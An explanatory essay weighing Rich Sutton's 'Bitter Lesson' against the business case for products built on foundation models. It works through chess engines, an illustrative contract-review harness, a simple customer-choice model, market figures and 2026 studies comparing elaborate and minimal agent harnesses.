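# Does the Bitter Lesson Mean That Products Built on AI Models Are Only Temporary?

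## Sutton's essay and the products built on AI models

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that methods able to use ever more computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Founders, investors and engineers now cite the essay when they argue about whether products that run on someone else's AI model can last or whether the next, better model will make them pointless.

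*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The strongest ones now come from a few model makers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. A product is a wrapper if its main capability comes from a foundation model that its seller did not train from scratch. A wrapper for one profession or industry, such as law or customer support, is a vertical product.

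### Cheaper computation

Sutton starts from the fact that computation gets exponentially cheaper. A researcher on a three-year project tends to treat the amount available as fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to get better results. But soon after the typical project ends, far more computation is available, and methods that can use it outperform those that can't.

That premise still holds for hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. It barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets, so the gain on real work may differ.

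### Chess, step by step

Chess is Sutton's first example, and it shows most clearly what he means by search, learning and a general method.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) explain in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that every chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, which is called search, and scores the positions it reaches. The computation needed for search grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead. If each side has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means 10,000 positions, and six means a million. Alan Turing's early chess algorithm, which people had to work through by hand, took 15 to 30 minutes a move and looked only two moves ahead.

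Human knowledge went mainly into scoring positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, did this. Its programmers wrote down features that matter to a good player, such as the pieces each side has left, how freely they move, pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature φ had a weight w, and the weighted sum w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … was the position's score. More hand-written rules determined which lines the program followed further and which it dropped, and neither the features nor the rules were of any use outside chess.

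Programmers could make a chess program stronger by scoring positions more cleverly or by searching deeper. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on special chess chips and examined around 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton recalls that the win dismayed researchers who had worked on capturing human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play that way.

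Sutton simplifies this a little too much. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen pointed out in notes on the essay that Deep Blue also scored positions with about 8,000 features, many of them drawn from expert study of games that its predecessors had lost. One concerned a rook stuck behind a pawn that might soon capture something, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in a game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid, which seems right, because it won with both massive search and a great deal of chess knowledge.

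The longer record does favour computation. Thompson and colleagues collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with about 242 more Elo points, a measure of playing strength. A player with that advantage should take about four-fifths of the points in a match. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the differences in strength. That figure deserves some caution, because methods improved over the same decades as machines got faster, and a regression has trouble separating the two effects. The same paper cites a test indicating that a modern chess algorithm would have reached Kasparov's level on a single ordinary computer from 1994.

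Learning came later. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, had no hand-written features. It had a neural network that took in a position and put out two things: a probability p for each possible move, and a guess v at the final result. The network began with random settings, so its first games were nonsense. Training then ran in a cycle:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it tries out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. How often it visits each move gives a new set of move probabilities, π, usually better than the network's first guess.
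2. The game ends with a result z: a win (+1), a draw (0) or a loss (−1).
3. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach the ones the search arrived at. The third keeps the parameters small.
4. The next games use the improved network.

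AlphaZero's network guides its search, and the search results become the network's training targets. The only chess knowledge the system is given is the rules. The cycle needs computation, and DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips just to generate the training games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training.

In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a longer match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match was not a clean comparison of methods, but the gap in positions still matters because AlphaZero had already done much of its computation in training.

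The same algorithm, with almost identical settings, also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Each game needed its own training run, though, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The procedure is therefore general, but the trained network can be as narrow as any hand-built chess program. A general method in Sutton's sense is a procedure that doesn't depend on facts about one domain and keeps getting better results as computation grows. He names two kinds, search and learning.

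Stockfish itself eventually switched entirely to neural networks for scoring, when its team removed the hand-written scoring from version 16.1 in 2024. Version 19, from 2026, learned from hundreds of billions of positions. Human knowledge is now only a small part of the program, but the developers still design some of the network's inputs, and in version 19 they added new features for pairs of pawns.

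### The other cases and the four observations

Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting the game's special features. Sutton judges that effort irrelevant, or worse, once search worked at scale alongside learning from self-play.

In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that needed much more computation, and the statistical methods won. Deep learning later went further in the same direction, with huge training sets. In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Sutton says modern neural networks use only a few basic assumptions about images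 and do far better. Nielsen thinks Sutton overstates the vision example, since the best image networks have long used image-specific ideas.

Sutton draws four observations from these histories. AI researchers often try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying to the researcher. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. He advises building in ways to discover things rather than what people have already discovered.

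Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other and because built-in knowledge makes a system more complicated and so harder to scale.

Sutton also gives no dates. Nielsen's main complaint is that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so readers can't tell from it what works best over the next decade. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997.

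In his essay, Sutton measures success by how well a system plays games or recognizes speech and images. He discusses the price of computation, but not firms, customers or other prices. He also leaves out who owns the winning method, who pays to run it, and what a buyer might want besides the best result. The people who lose out in his examples are researchers whose approach became outdated.

### How "wrapper" became an insult

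Programmers used the word "wrapper" long before chatbots, for a function that mainly calls another piece of code and adds little of its own. By 2023, "GPT wrapper" was a put-down for start-ups whose products ran on OpenAI's GPT models. According to the newsletter Latent Space (2024), people constantly derided such companies that year. The investor Elad Gil discussed in *Defensibility & Competition* whether "a mere wrapper on top of GPT" could ever be defended against imitators.

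The complaint had merit. Command AI's *How to differentiate a thin GPT wrapper from a THICK GPT wrapper* (2023) describes building a thin wrapper on a free Saturday. The builder makes a browser extension in the morning, writes a few lines of instructions to precede whatever the user types, connects the extension to OpenAI's programming interface after lunch, and publishes it by half past one. A search then turns up many rival writing assistants. Eric Olson, who runs Consensus, a search tool for scientific papers that is itself open to the charge, called the label the biggest insult an AI start-up could get. Olson (2024), in *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will ‘steamroll’ AI startups*, answered that plenty of respectable companies fit the description, such as Salesforce, a thin layer over an Oracle database, and Delta, a thin layer over Boeing's planes.

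*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act uses the more neutral term "downstream provider" for a company that integrates an AI model into its own system. The term covers sellers of wrappers and also model makers that build products on their own models.

### One request through a contract-review product

The Saturday extension sends one request and returns one answer. Most products that companies pay for do more. Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer's legal department uses a product that reviews suppliers' contracts.

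A lawyer opens a forty-page contract in the company's document system and clicks "Review". Before any model is involved, the product's code uses the click to determine which document to open, who is asking, and what kind of review to run.

Next the code builds the prompt, the text the model will receive. It starts from a template with instructions on the task and the form of the answer, then adds a supply-contract checklist written by commercial lawyers the seller hired.

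Then it collects the contract, the company's rules for suppliers, and earlier agreements with the same firm, leaving out anything this lawyer has no right to see. It does this through connectors, which are pieces of software that let an AI product read from or write to other systems. The rules require a supplier to accept liability for at least twelve months' fees, but two years ago the company allowed this supplier to accept liability for only six. No model could have learned either fact in training, and facts of this sort are called private context.

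The code now sends everything to the servers of the model maker, which charges by the token. The model returns either a finished review or a request to use a tool, for instance to search the older agreements for the word "indemnity". If it requests a tool, the code runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a typical loop of this kind, in which the code assembles the context, calls the model, decides whether the output is a final answer or a tool call, collects the tool's result, checks whether the text has grown long enough to need condensing, and repeats. The cost grows with each round because the code normally resends the accumulated text with every call. A forty-page contract might come to 25,000 tokens, so five calls would use more than 100,000.

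When the review arrives, ordinary code checks that every clause the review quotes appears word for word in the contract, and that each item on the checklist has an answer. If either check fails, the code sends the work back. The verifier in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) has the same purpose. It tests whether the task is done instead of relying on the model's claim that it is.

Finally, the product adds comments in the margin of the contract, including one noting that clause 14 caps liability at three months' fees. It also saves a record of the review in the contract database, which the company treats as authoritative (its system of record). The lawyer reads the comments, accepts some and deletes others.

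Engineers call the software around the model a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. It includes the prompts, the tools, the handling of memory and the control code. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness governs what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run and when the work may stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses a broader definition, "Agent = Model + Harness", which counts everything except the model, even the choice of which model to use. By that definition, the lawyers' checklist is also part of the harness. It is still useful to distinguish the checklist from the software, because lawyers wrote one and engineers the other, and a better model may not affect both in the same way.

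The contract reviewer, then, has six parts that could fare differently when a better model arrives:

| Part | In the contract reviewer |
|---|---|
| Control code | The prompt template, the loop, the search tool and the check on quotations |
| Domain expertise | The lawyers' checklist for supply contracts |
| Private records | The twelve-month rule and the earlier deal at six months |
| Workflow integration | The button in the document system, the access rights, the margin comments and the database entry |
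| Position against the model maker | The company that supplies the model may offer contract review itself |
| Cost | The tokens for every call, set against what the legal department pays |

The lawyer could also skip the product and give the contract to a general agent, a model maker's all-purpose product that can work with files, tools and a computer. A general agent also has a harness, supplied by the model maker, but it doesn't come with the twelve-month rule or the old agreements. Somebody at the company would have to connect it to the files or paste them in.

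## From research methods to products: the argument and its missing step

Sutton wrote about researchers, but founders have come to read the essay as a forecast about their companies. Lukas Petersson developed this reading in *AI Founder's Bitter Lesson*, a series of blog posts he began in January 2025. Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. He thinks founders are repeating the researchers' mistake by writing software that makes today's model reliable at one narrow job, which a better model then does without that software. He expects general agents to overtake vertical products.

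### The argument in seven steps

The argument is easier to judge with its premises numbered. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. In the long run, general methods that use more computation beat methods that depend on built-in human knowledge.
2. Computation will keep getting cheaper and model makers will keep buying more of it, so foundation models will go on improving at a wide range of tasks.
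3. Most of what a wrapper adds to its model is human knowledge of how to do the task, such as instructions, fixed sequences of steps and checks that catch the model's mistakes.
4. A better model needs less of this help, so the wrapper's lead over the bare model shrinks.
5. Model makers sell the same models inside general agents, which work for any profession and which many customers already pay for.
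6. Once the wrapper performs no better than the general agent, nothing else keeps its customers.
7. Wrappers are therefore temporary.

A wrapper that charges extra gets into trouble as soon as its lead is worth less than the extra price. This can happen long before the lead disappears, so the argument doesn't require a perfect model. The argument also explains why founders may not see the trouble coming. Sutton observed that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and a founder who adds ten checks does have a better product that month.

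In *Two Ways to Win in the Post-software Era* (2025), Sumeet Singh argues that most founders are building specialist AI tools the way they would have built ordinary software a decade ago, and that those tools face irrelevance within 18 months. Singh is a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and now runs his own fund.

Increased spending, like cheaper chips, is a reason to expect better models. Casado (2025) points out in *Bitter Economics* that a company could never speed up an ordinary software project much by spending more, since extra people often slow the work down. With AI, he says, a small team with enough data and chips can turn a large sum of money into a working system, and improve it by spending more. This threatens any small company that relied on richer rivals being unable to buy a better product.

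Casado doesn't conclude that AI will replace other software, though. He calls AI "often a tremendously inefficient way to solve a problem". In the contract reviewer, for example, ordinary code checks quotations at almost no cost, while using a model would cost more and might give the wrong answer. Casado thinks AI companies will do better in large markets that ordinary software never served well. He is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and he tells fellow investors that large sums can now be put to useful work. The essay has no figures on returns.

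### Why Petersson thinks nothing else keeps the customers

Step 6 carries most of the weight, and Petersson defends it with a list from business strategy. In *7 Powers* (2016), Hamilton Helmer named seven sources of lasting advantage. Petersson concludes that none of them protects a vertical product against a general agent, except exclusive control of some valuable resource, which he considers rare. Applied to the contract reviewer, the case goes roughly like this:

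| Source of advantage | What it means | The case that the contract reviewer lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale economies | Cost per customer falls as the seller grows | Its main cost is tokens, which it buys from a much larger company |
| Network economies | Each new user makes the product more useful to the others | One legal department gains little when another signs up |
| Counter-positioning | A rival can't copy the product without hurting its own business | A model maker loses nothing by offering contract review |
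| Switching costs | Customers lose money or time by leaving | A general agent that can use the same files and screens as an employee needs little setting up |
| Branding | Customers pay more for a trusted name | The model makers are better known |
| Cornered resource | The seller alone has something valuable | Possible, if it has data that nobody else may use |
| Process power | Rivals can't copy the seller's way of working even after years of trying | A young company hasn't had the years |

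Helmer's list covers the advantages that let a company earn unusually high profits for a long time. Plenty of firms stay in business without any of them, so a wrapper that has none of the seven could still be worth starting.

The row on switching costs matters most, because customers who can't easily leave may stay with a product that is no longer better. Here the argument depends on how much the general agent resembles a new colleague. In the Hacker News discussion of Petersson's first chapter, *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson* (2025), readers debated the idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could take on much as it takes on a person. One reader, hitchstory, noted that someone would still have to check its output and control its access to the company's systems. The customer would have to do this work, which adds to the cost of switching.

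### Objections to the lesson itself

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that human ingenuity moves elsewhere, rather than disappearing, when learning replaces hand-written rules. For example, people had designed the image-recognition networks of the time around the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Making a network learn that from examples would have increased the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

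Brooks also gave an example of what goes wrong when knowledge is missing. A network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. But the colour a camera records varies with the light, and the network had not learned to allow for that. Its makers could collect more labelled pictures, but Brooks says this only moves the human work into the labels. He says the same of designing networks for particular problems and chips for particular networks.

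He also complained about cost. He wrote that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of 2019, and that computation per chip was on course to double every twenty years instead of every year. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. His own proposed lesson was to count the total cost of any solution, including all the human work.

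Some of this is now out of date. Chip performance per dollar has kept growing fast, although engineers achieved that partly with specialised designs, as Brooks expected. In a later Hacker News thread, *"The Bitter Lesson" is wrong. Well sort of*, a commenter called rhaps0dy wrote that even the image networks Brooks mentioned seem to be falling out of use. The same commenter argued that anyone building a system to use right now should of course add hand-coded knowledge, but that such knowledge has contributed little to AI's long-term progress.

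Sutton has since agreed with part of Brooks's case. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said researchers do need "fancy algorithms", but ones that improve with more computation, and that the lesson had never claimed otherwise. It is still disputed how much of the human work researchers must repeat for every new task. Brooks's point raises a problem for wrappers, because if human work moves into training, a model maker can do it once and sell the result to everyone.

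Sutton himself questions whether language models, the kind of foundation model behind most wrappers, are an example of his lesson. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in *Richard Sutton* that people cite the essay to justify building ever larger language models. Sutton replied that these models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen when it acts, and that it has no goal in the world by which to tell a good action from a bad one. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be one more instance of the lesson.

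Patel answered that developers can start with a language model and then train it by reinforcement learning. Models had by then reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and getting the right answer looks like a goal. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, since a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves. He accepted that researchers could in principle begin with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice they get locked into the human-knowledge approach and lose to people who didn't start with it.

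Sutton and Patel disagreed less than they seemed to. Patel said that the people who build language models also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience. The remaining question is whether text written by people is a good place to start. Sutton's best evidence is AlphaZero, which beat its predecessor AlphaGo without learning from human games, while Patel's is the recent success of models that started from human text.

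By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They improved enormously with computation, but he expects the finite supply of human text to hold them back eventually. He called machine-generated training data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulation of it. Khurram Javed, his former student, added that people still have to decide which data are good. The host objected that developers can measure which data improve the model, and that newer self-driving companies have trained largely in simulation. Javed replied that engineers built those simulators and kept correcting them. Sutton has an interest here too, because he and Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning. He mentioned on the podcast that he had talked to the hosts that day about investing.

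If Sutton is right, today's foundation models will be the next systems to lose to a more general method, and their makers will be at risk too. A wrapper that can switch models might cope with that change better than a company that has spent billions training one. But an agent that kept learning on the job would also pick up a customer's habits and rules, the kind of knowledge a wrapper seller hopes to charge for. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that needn't apply to the next seventy years.

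### What Sutton compares and what a buyer compares

Even if the lesson holds and foundation models keep improving, the argument still needs a reason why the general method's better performance would make customers leave. Sutton's essay doesn't provide one, because it compares methods on a fixed task. Two chess programs play by the same rules for the same points, so the one that wins more often is better.

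The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale keeps winning but asks which other problems are enough like search and learning for the Bitter Lesson to apply.

When a legal department chooses a product, the task isn't fixed. The contract reviewer has the twelve-month liability rule, the earlier deal at six months and a button in the document system. A general agent has none of these until someone supplies them. It could reason much better about law and still give worse advice about clause 14 because it has never seen the rule. The department may also care about who can see the files, who is responsible for mistakes, and what it would take to retrain forty lawyers.

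The buyer's choice also differs from Sutton's cases in that the losing side can usually get the winning method. Researchers who had spent years on chess knowledge couldn't build Deep Blue into their programs. When a better foundation model comes out, the contract reviewer's engineers can normally switch to it within days. Their product then improves along with the general agent, though the gap between them shrinks.

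Two commenters on Petersson's *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson* noticed the gap. One, antonvs, wrote that the lesson is about developing new AI and has little bearing on applications of it. The other, CharlieDigital, argued that no model, however good, can know about a drug trial whose records are spread across several of a company's own systems.

In reply, a user called energy123 expected this problem to disappear, like the elaborate prompts of 2022 and 2023, as models take in longer texts and agents fetch the records themselves. According to iandanforth, a tool that collects a company's context takes about two weeks to build, and the hard part is getting a drug company to give the tool access to its email and documents. Then lolinder pointed out that if data is what counts, established software suppliers will win, because they already have the data and the customer's trust. So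 private context can protect a product, but that product may come from an established supplier rather than a start-up.

How long a product has before a model can replace it also matters. One commenter, jonnycat, imagined someone in 2000 with an idea for an excellent spam filter. A language model can now filter spam, but that would have been a poor reason not to start the company. Another commenter expected general AI to replace most office workers within five years, which would leave a founder much less time.

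### Three senses of "temporary"

People who call wrappers temporary may mean that the code will not last, that the product will lose its advantage, or that the company will disappear, perhaps along with the whole business of selling applications built on models. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

Code is the easiest case. Raykar (2025) describes programmers who keep folders of instructions for an AI coding tool, with separate roles such as planner, user-story writer and code reviewer. The files are long, full of capital letters and pleading, and sometimes include step-by-step instructions for how the model should think. Raykar objects that they build in assumptions, the mistake Sutton warned researchers about. If someone deletes half of these files after a new model comes out, those files were temporary, but the product may be better without them. Stockfish's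 developers removed decades of hand-written chess knowledge, and Stockfish is still one of the strongest chess programs.

A product can lose its advantage even if its code works exactly as before. A contract-review tool may still find every bad clause it found last year, but if a general agent now finds them too, a lawyer has less reason to pay for both.

A company can outlast its first product. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms and legal departments, began with an assistant. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe its later expansion into a platform on which others in the legal industry work (*Harvey's strategic evolution*, Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026). If a general agent replaced the assistant, Harvey would lose a product but might survive. The application layer can also grow while individual sellers fail. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm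 that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on applications. That category includes every user-facing product built on a model, so the figure doesn't show how much wrappers earned.

### A simple model of the customer's choice

A wrapper can lose its advantage over the best general agent available and still keep its customers. We can show how with simple algebra, comparing the two for one user over one month.

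- **S** is the value of the wrapper's better performance.
- **C** is the value of the private context and integration that the wrapper has and the general agent lacks.
- **K** is the switching cost, spread over time. If leaving would cost $480 once and the customer looks two years ahead, K is $20 a month.
- **P** is the extra price of the wrapper. If the customer pays for a general agent anyway, P is the wrapper's whole price.

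An existing customer stays if S + C + K > P. A new customer has no old arrangement to give up, so they buy if S + C > P. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better model comes out and S falls from $40 to $5 while nothing else changes.

| Per user per month | Before the new model | After it |
|---|---|---|
| S, better performance | $40 | $5 |
| C, context and integration | $15 | $15 |
| K, switching cost | $20 | $20 |
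| P, extra price | $30 | $30 |
| New customer, S + C | $55, buys | $20, doesn't buy |
| Existing customer, S + C + K | $75, stays | $40, stays |

New sales stop once S drops below P − C, which is $15. Existing customers stay until S drops below P − C − K, which is −$5, so they would leave only if the wrapper became noticeably worse than the general agent. That can happen, for instance, if old control code interferes with a new model.

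The seller might not notice much at first. If a tenth of its customers left each year for unrelated reasons, such as mergers and closures, and nobody replaced them, it would take between six and seven years to lose half. To attract new customers again, the seller has to charge less than $20, but existing customers would get the lower price too. With 1,000 existing users, a cut from $30 to $19 loses $11,000 a month, so the seller needs 579 new users to recover that revenue, before paying for their tokens.

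C also varies between customers. A manufacturer with twenty years of supplier agreements might put C at $60, and a small firm with a handful of contracts at $5. After the fall in S, every new customer whose C is above $25 still buys. The market shrinks, leaving mostly organisations with a lot of private context. A buyer that has already built its work around a general agent is harder to sell to, because it would bear the switching cost if it adopted the wrapper.

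The Bitter Lesson applies directly only to S, and only to the part of that lead that comes from built-in knowledge. Petersson's conclusion also requires C and K to be small. Their size depends on things that have little to do with search and learning, such as whether a database's owner lets outside software connect to it.

### How the forecasts have fared

Nearly two years after Petersson's first chapter, model makers do sell general agents that compete with vertical products. Monasterio (2026) recalls in *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* that Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its general agent for office work, in late January 2026. One handled legal tasks, including contract review. Within days, software, financial services and asset management companies had lost an estimated $285 billion in market value. Shares in Thomson Reuters, a large legal publisher,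 fell by as much as 18%. These falls reflected investors' expectations, and nobody had yet counted lost customers.

Harvey sells to the same lawyers and kept growing. Dina's *Harvey raises at a $15.5bn valuation* (2026) reported in August that the company had $350 million in annualised revenue and was in talks to raise $500 million at a valuation 40% higher than five months earlier. A month later, Deutscher's *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams* (2026) reported that the round was complete. Finance looks similar. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* (2026) reports that revenue was rising at two start-ups that automate the routine work of junior bankers, even as people wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would soon put them out of business.

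Private investors weren't deterred either. Venture funding for business software reached a record $173 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Enterprise SaaS VC Trends* (2026). OpenAI and xAI accounted for $142 billion of that, but funding for other companies also grew from the previous quarter.

Growth like Harvey's suggests new customers still find S + C larger than P. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because revenue also rises when existing customers buy more, and a valuation reflects investors' hopes. Still, the collapse the strong version of the argument predicts hasn't followed an 18% fall in a competitor's shares.

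Spending across the market also supports Petersson. *Executive Summary*, a digest of Menlo's report, breaks down the $19 billion spent on AI applications. Companies spent $8.4 billion on general-purpose products, 5.3 times as much as the year before, and $7.3 billion on tools for single departments, such as coding and marketing, 4.1 times as much. They spent $3.5 billion on products for particular industries, three times as much. These growth rates imply that industry products fell from about a quarter of application spending in 2024 to under a fifth in 2025. Spending shifted from narrow products to broad ones, but model makers may have gained only part of it, because some general-purpose products are wrappers too.

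Monasterio expects many start-ups to fail. He writes that a foundation model could rebuild some of their products from a single prompt, "if not today, then within six months". But his list of advantages that model makers will struggle to copy is longer than Petersson's. It includes physical assets, network effects, data and, in industries where mistakes are expensive, trust. He runs Kalepa, which sells AI to insurers, so he has a business interest in believing in the last two. Singh's 18-month period ends in June 2027.

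## Prompts, tools and control code around the model

Control code seems the most vulnerable of the contract reviewer's six parts to Sutton's lesson. Researchers can test this by comparing an elaborate harness with a simple one on the same model, then repeating the comparison with stronger models. If the lesson applies, the gain from the elaborate harness should shrink as the models get stronger.

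Several groups ran comparisons of this kind in 2026. Most used coding agents, because a program can be scored by running its tests, without anyone having to judge whether the answer was good.

### What each piece is for

A coding agent uses the same loop as the contract reviewer. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model sends a request to run a failing test, reads the relevant files, edits one, and reruns the test until it passes.

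Without a harness, a language model can only produce text. It can write a program but can't run it, so it never learns that the program crashes. The simplest remedy is a shell, a tool that lets the model issue any command a programmer could type. Most harnesses go further. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, built one from separate components, so that they could switch each on and off:

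- **File tools** let the model read a limited part of a file, change a few lines, or find files by name. A shell can do all this too, but less tidily.
- **Context compression** deals with long sessions, which can outgrow the amount of text a model can take in. The harness moves long outputs into files, leaves a short preview, drops old messages and, if that isn't enough, has a model write a summary.
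- **Planning** gives the model a to-do list with at most one item in progress. The harness reminds the model of the list if it hasn't updated it for several rounds.
- **Subagents** take over part of the job. Each starts with an empty conversation and a restricted set of tools, and hands back a report.
- **Skills** are written instructions for jobs such as finding out why a program won't build. The prompt holds only a catalogue, and the model loads a skill when it needs one.

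Research systems often add a search procedure. The harness collects many candidate solutions, scores them, and picks which one the model should improve next.

Better models make some of this unnecessary, but not all of it. Even a very capable model can't open a file on a computer it has no connection to. A shell, a file system and the contract reviewer's link to the document system all give the model access. The to-do list, the reminders and the search procedure compensate for a weakness, because the model could in principle plan and explore by itself but doesn't do so reliably. Sutton's argument applies only to the code that compensates for a weakness. A few pieces are hard to classify. A special file-editing tool, for example, gives no access beyond what the shell provides, but it may keep an error-prone model from damaging a file.

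### More machinery on top of a shell

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, come close to testing this distinction directly. They used MLE-bench, a set of past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. The agent wins a medal if its entry would have earned one against the human competitors. Every run had the same graphics chip, processor cores and memory.

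The first experiment tested the effect of giving a model access to files and a shell. In one version, the model received a description of the task and the data and had to write a complete program in a single reply. If the program crashed, the harness sent back the error message. In the other version, the same model worked in a folder with the data and could run commands. Each version had six hours. This access produced by far the largest improvement in the study, especially with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, two strong Chinese open-weight models. Gemma 4, a weaker model, also improved.

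Next they gave the agent 24 hours and added search. The harness ran one session after another, and a rule decided which earlier solution each new session built on: the latest, the best, one picked to balance good solutions against little-explored ones, or none. The choice of rule made no significant difference. The largest average gap between any two rules was 2.7 places on a scale of 100, and its margin of error included zero.

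Then they removed the search and let one session run for the full 24 hours. The harness prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped, and gave it small tools for submitting an entry, checking the time left and running jobs in the background. This plain agent, which they call Malena, won more medals than any of the search rules.

Extra agents didn't help either. On a smaller set of contests, Malena won medals in 55.7% of runs. The rate was 45.2% when the prompt encouraged it to delegate work to subagents, 52.4% when three copies worked side by side, and 33.3% when three copies could send each other messages.

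Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published harnesses for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of contests, against 47.1% for the best of the others. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, however, MLEvolve did better on average. MLEvolve asks the model for one program at a time and does the searching itself. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the search procedure substitutes for an ability that stronger models already have. The session logs also fit this explanation. Without being told to search this way, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 built one general program, reused its parts, tried variations, and towards the end concentrated on combining their best results.

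Malena is more than a bare model, though. It runs on OpenCode, a full open-source coding harness with its own file tools and automatic compression, so the experiment shows that more machinery on top of a good general harness added nothing. The researchers may also have understood their own agent better than their rivals' systems, although they fixed bugs in the other harnesses to reduce that advantage.

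The plain session's input also cost more. With GLM 5.2, its tokens cost about $12.12 a run, compared with $1.95 for a harness called AiScientist, because the plain session is one conversation that keeps growing, while AiScientist repeatedly starts new ones. The difference hardly mattered in this study, since renting the graphics chip for a day costs between $24 and $85. A product that reviews contracts has no such bill, so a sixfold difference in token costs could decide whether it makes money.

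### Gains that shrink on one task and appear on another

The best-known evidence that harnesses lose value comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if the project's tests pass after its fix. Hu and colleagues used public leaderboard results to compare fuller harnesses with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a shell.

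With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of the tasks, and a fuller harness called OpenHands solved 13.6 points more. With Claude 4 Sonnet, released a few months later, mini-SWE-agent solved 64.9% and OpenHands only 5.5 points more. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because mini-SWE-agent left fewer tasks unsolved with the newer model. But OpenHands's gain also shrank as a share of the tasks mini-SWE-agent failed, from 29% to 16%.

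Because leaderboard entries come from different teams, Hu and colleagues also ran their own test on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. They paired mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the oldest, helped the middle ones much more, and was only 0.6 points ahead with the newest. A complicated harness may be too hard for weak models to use and unnecessary for strong ones.

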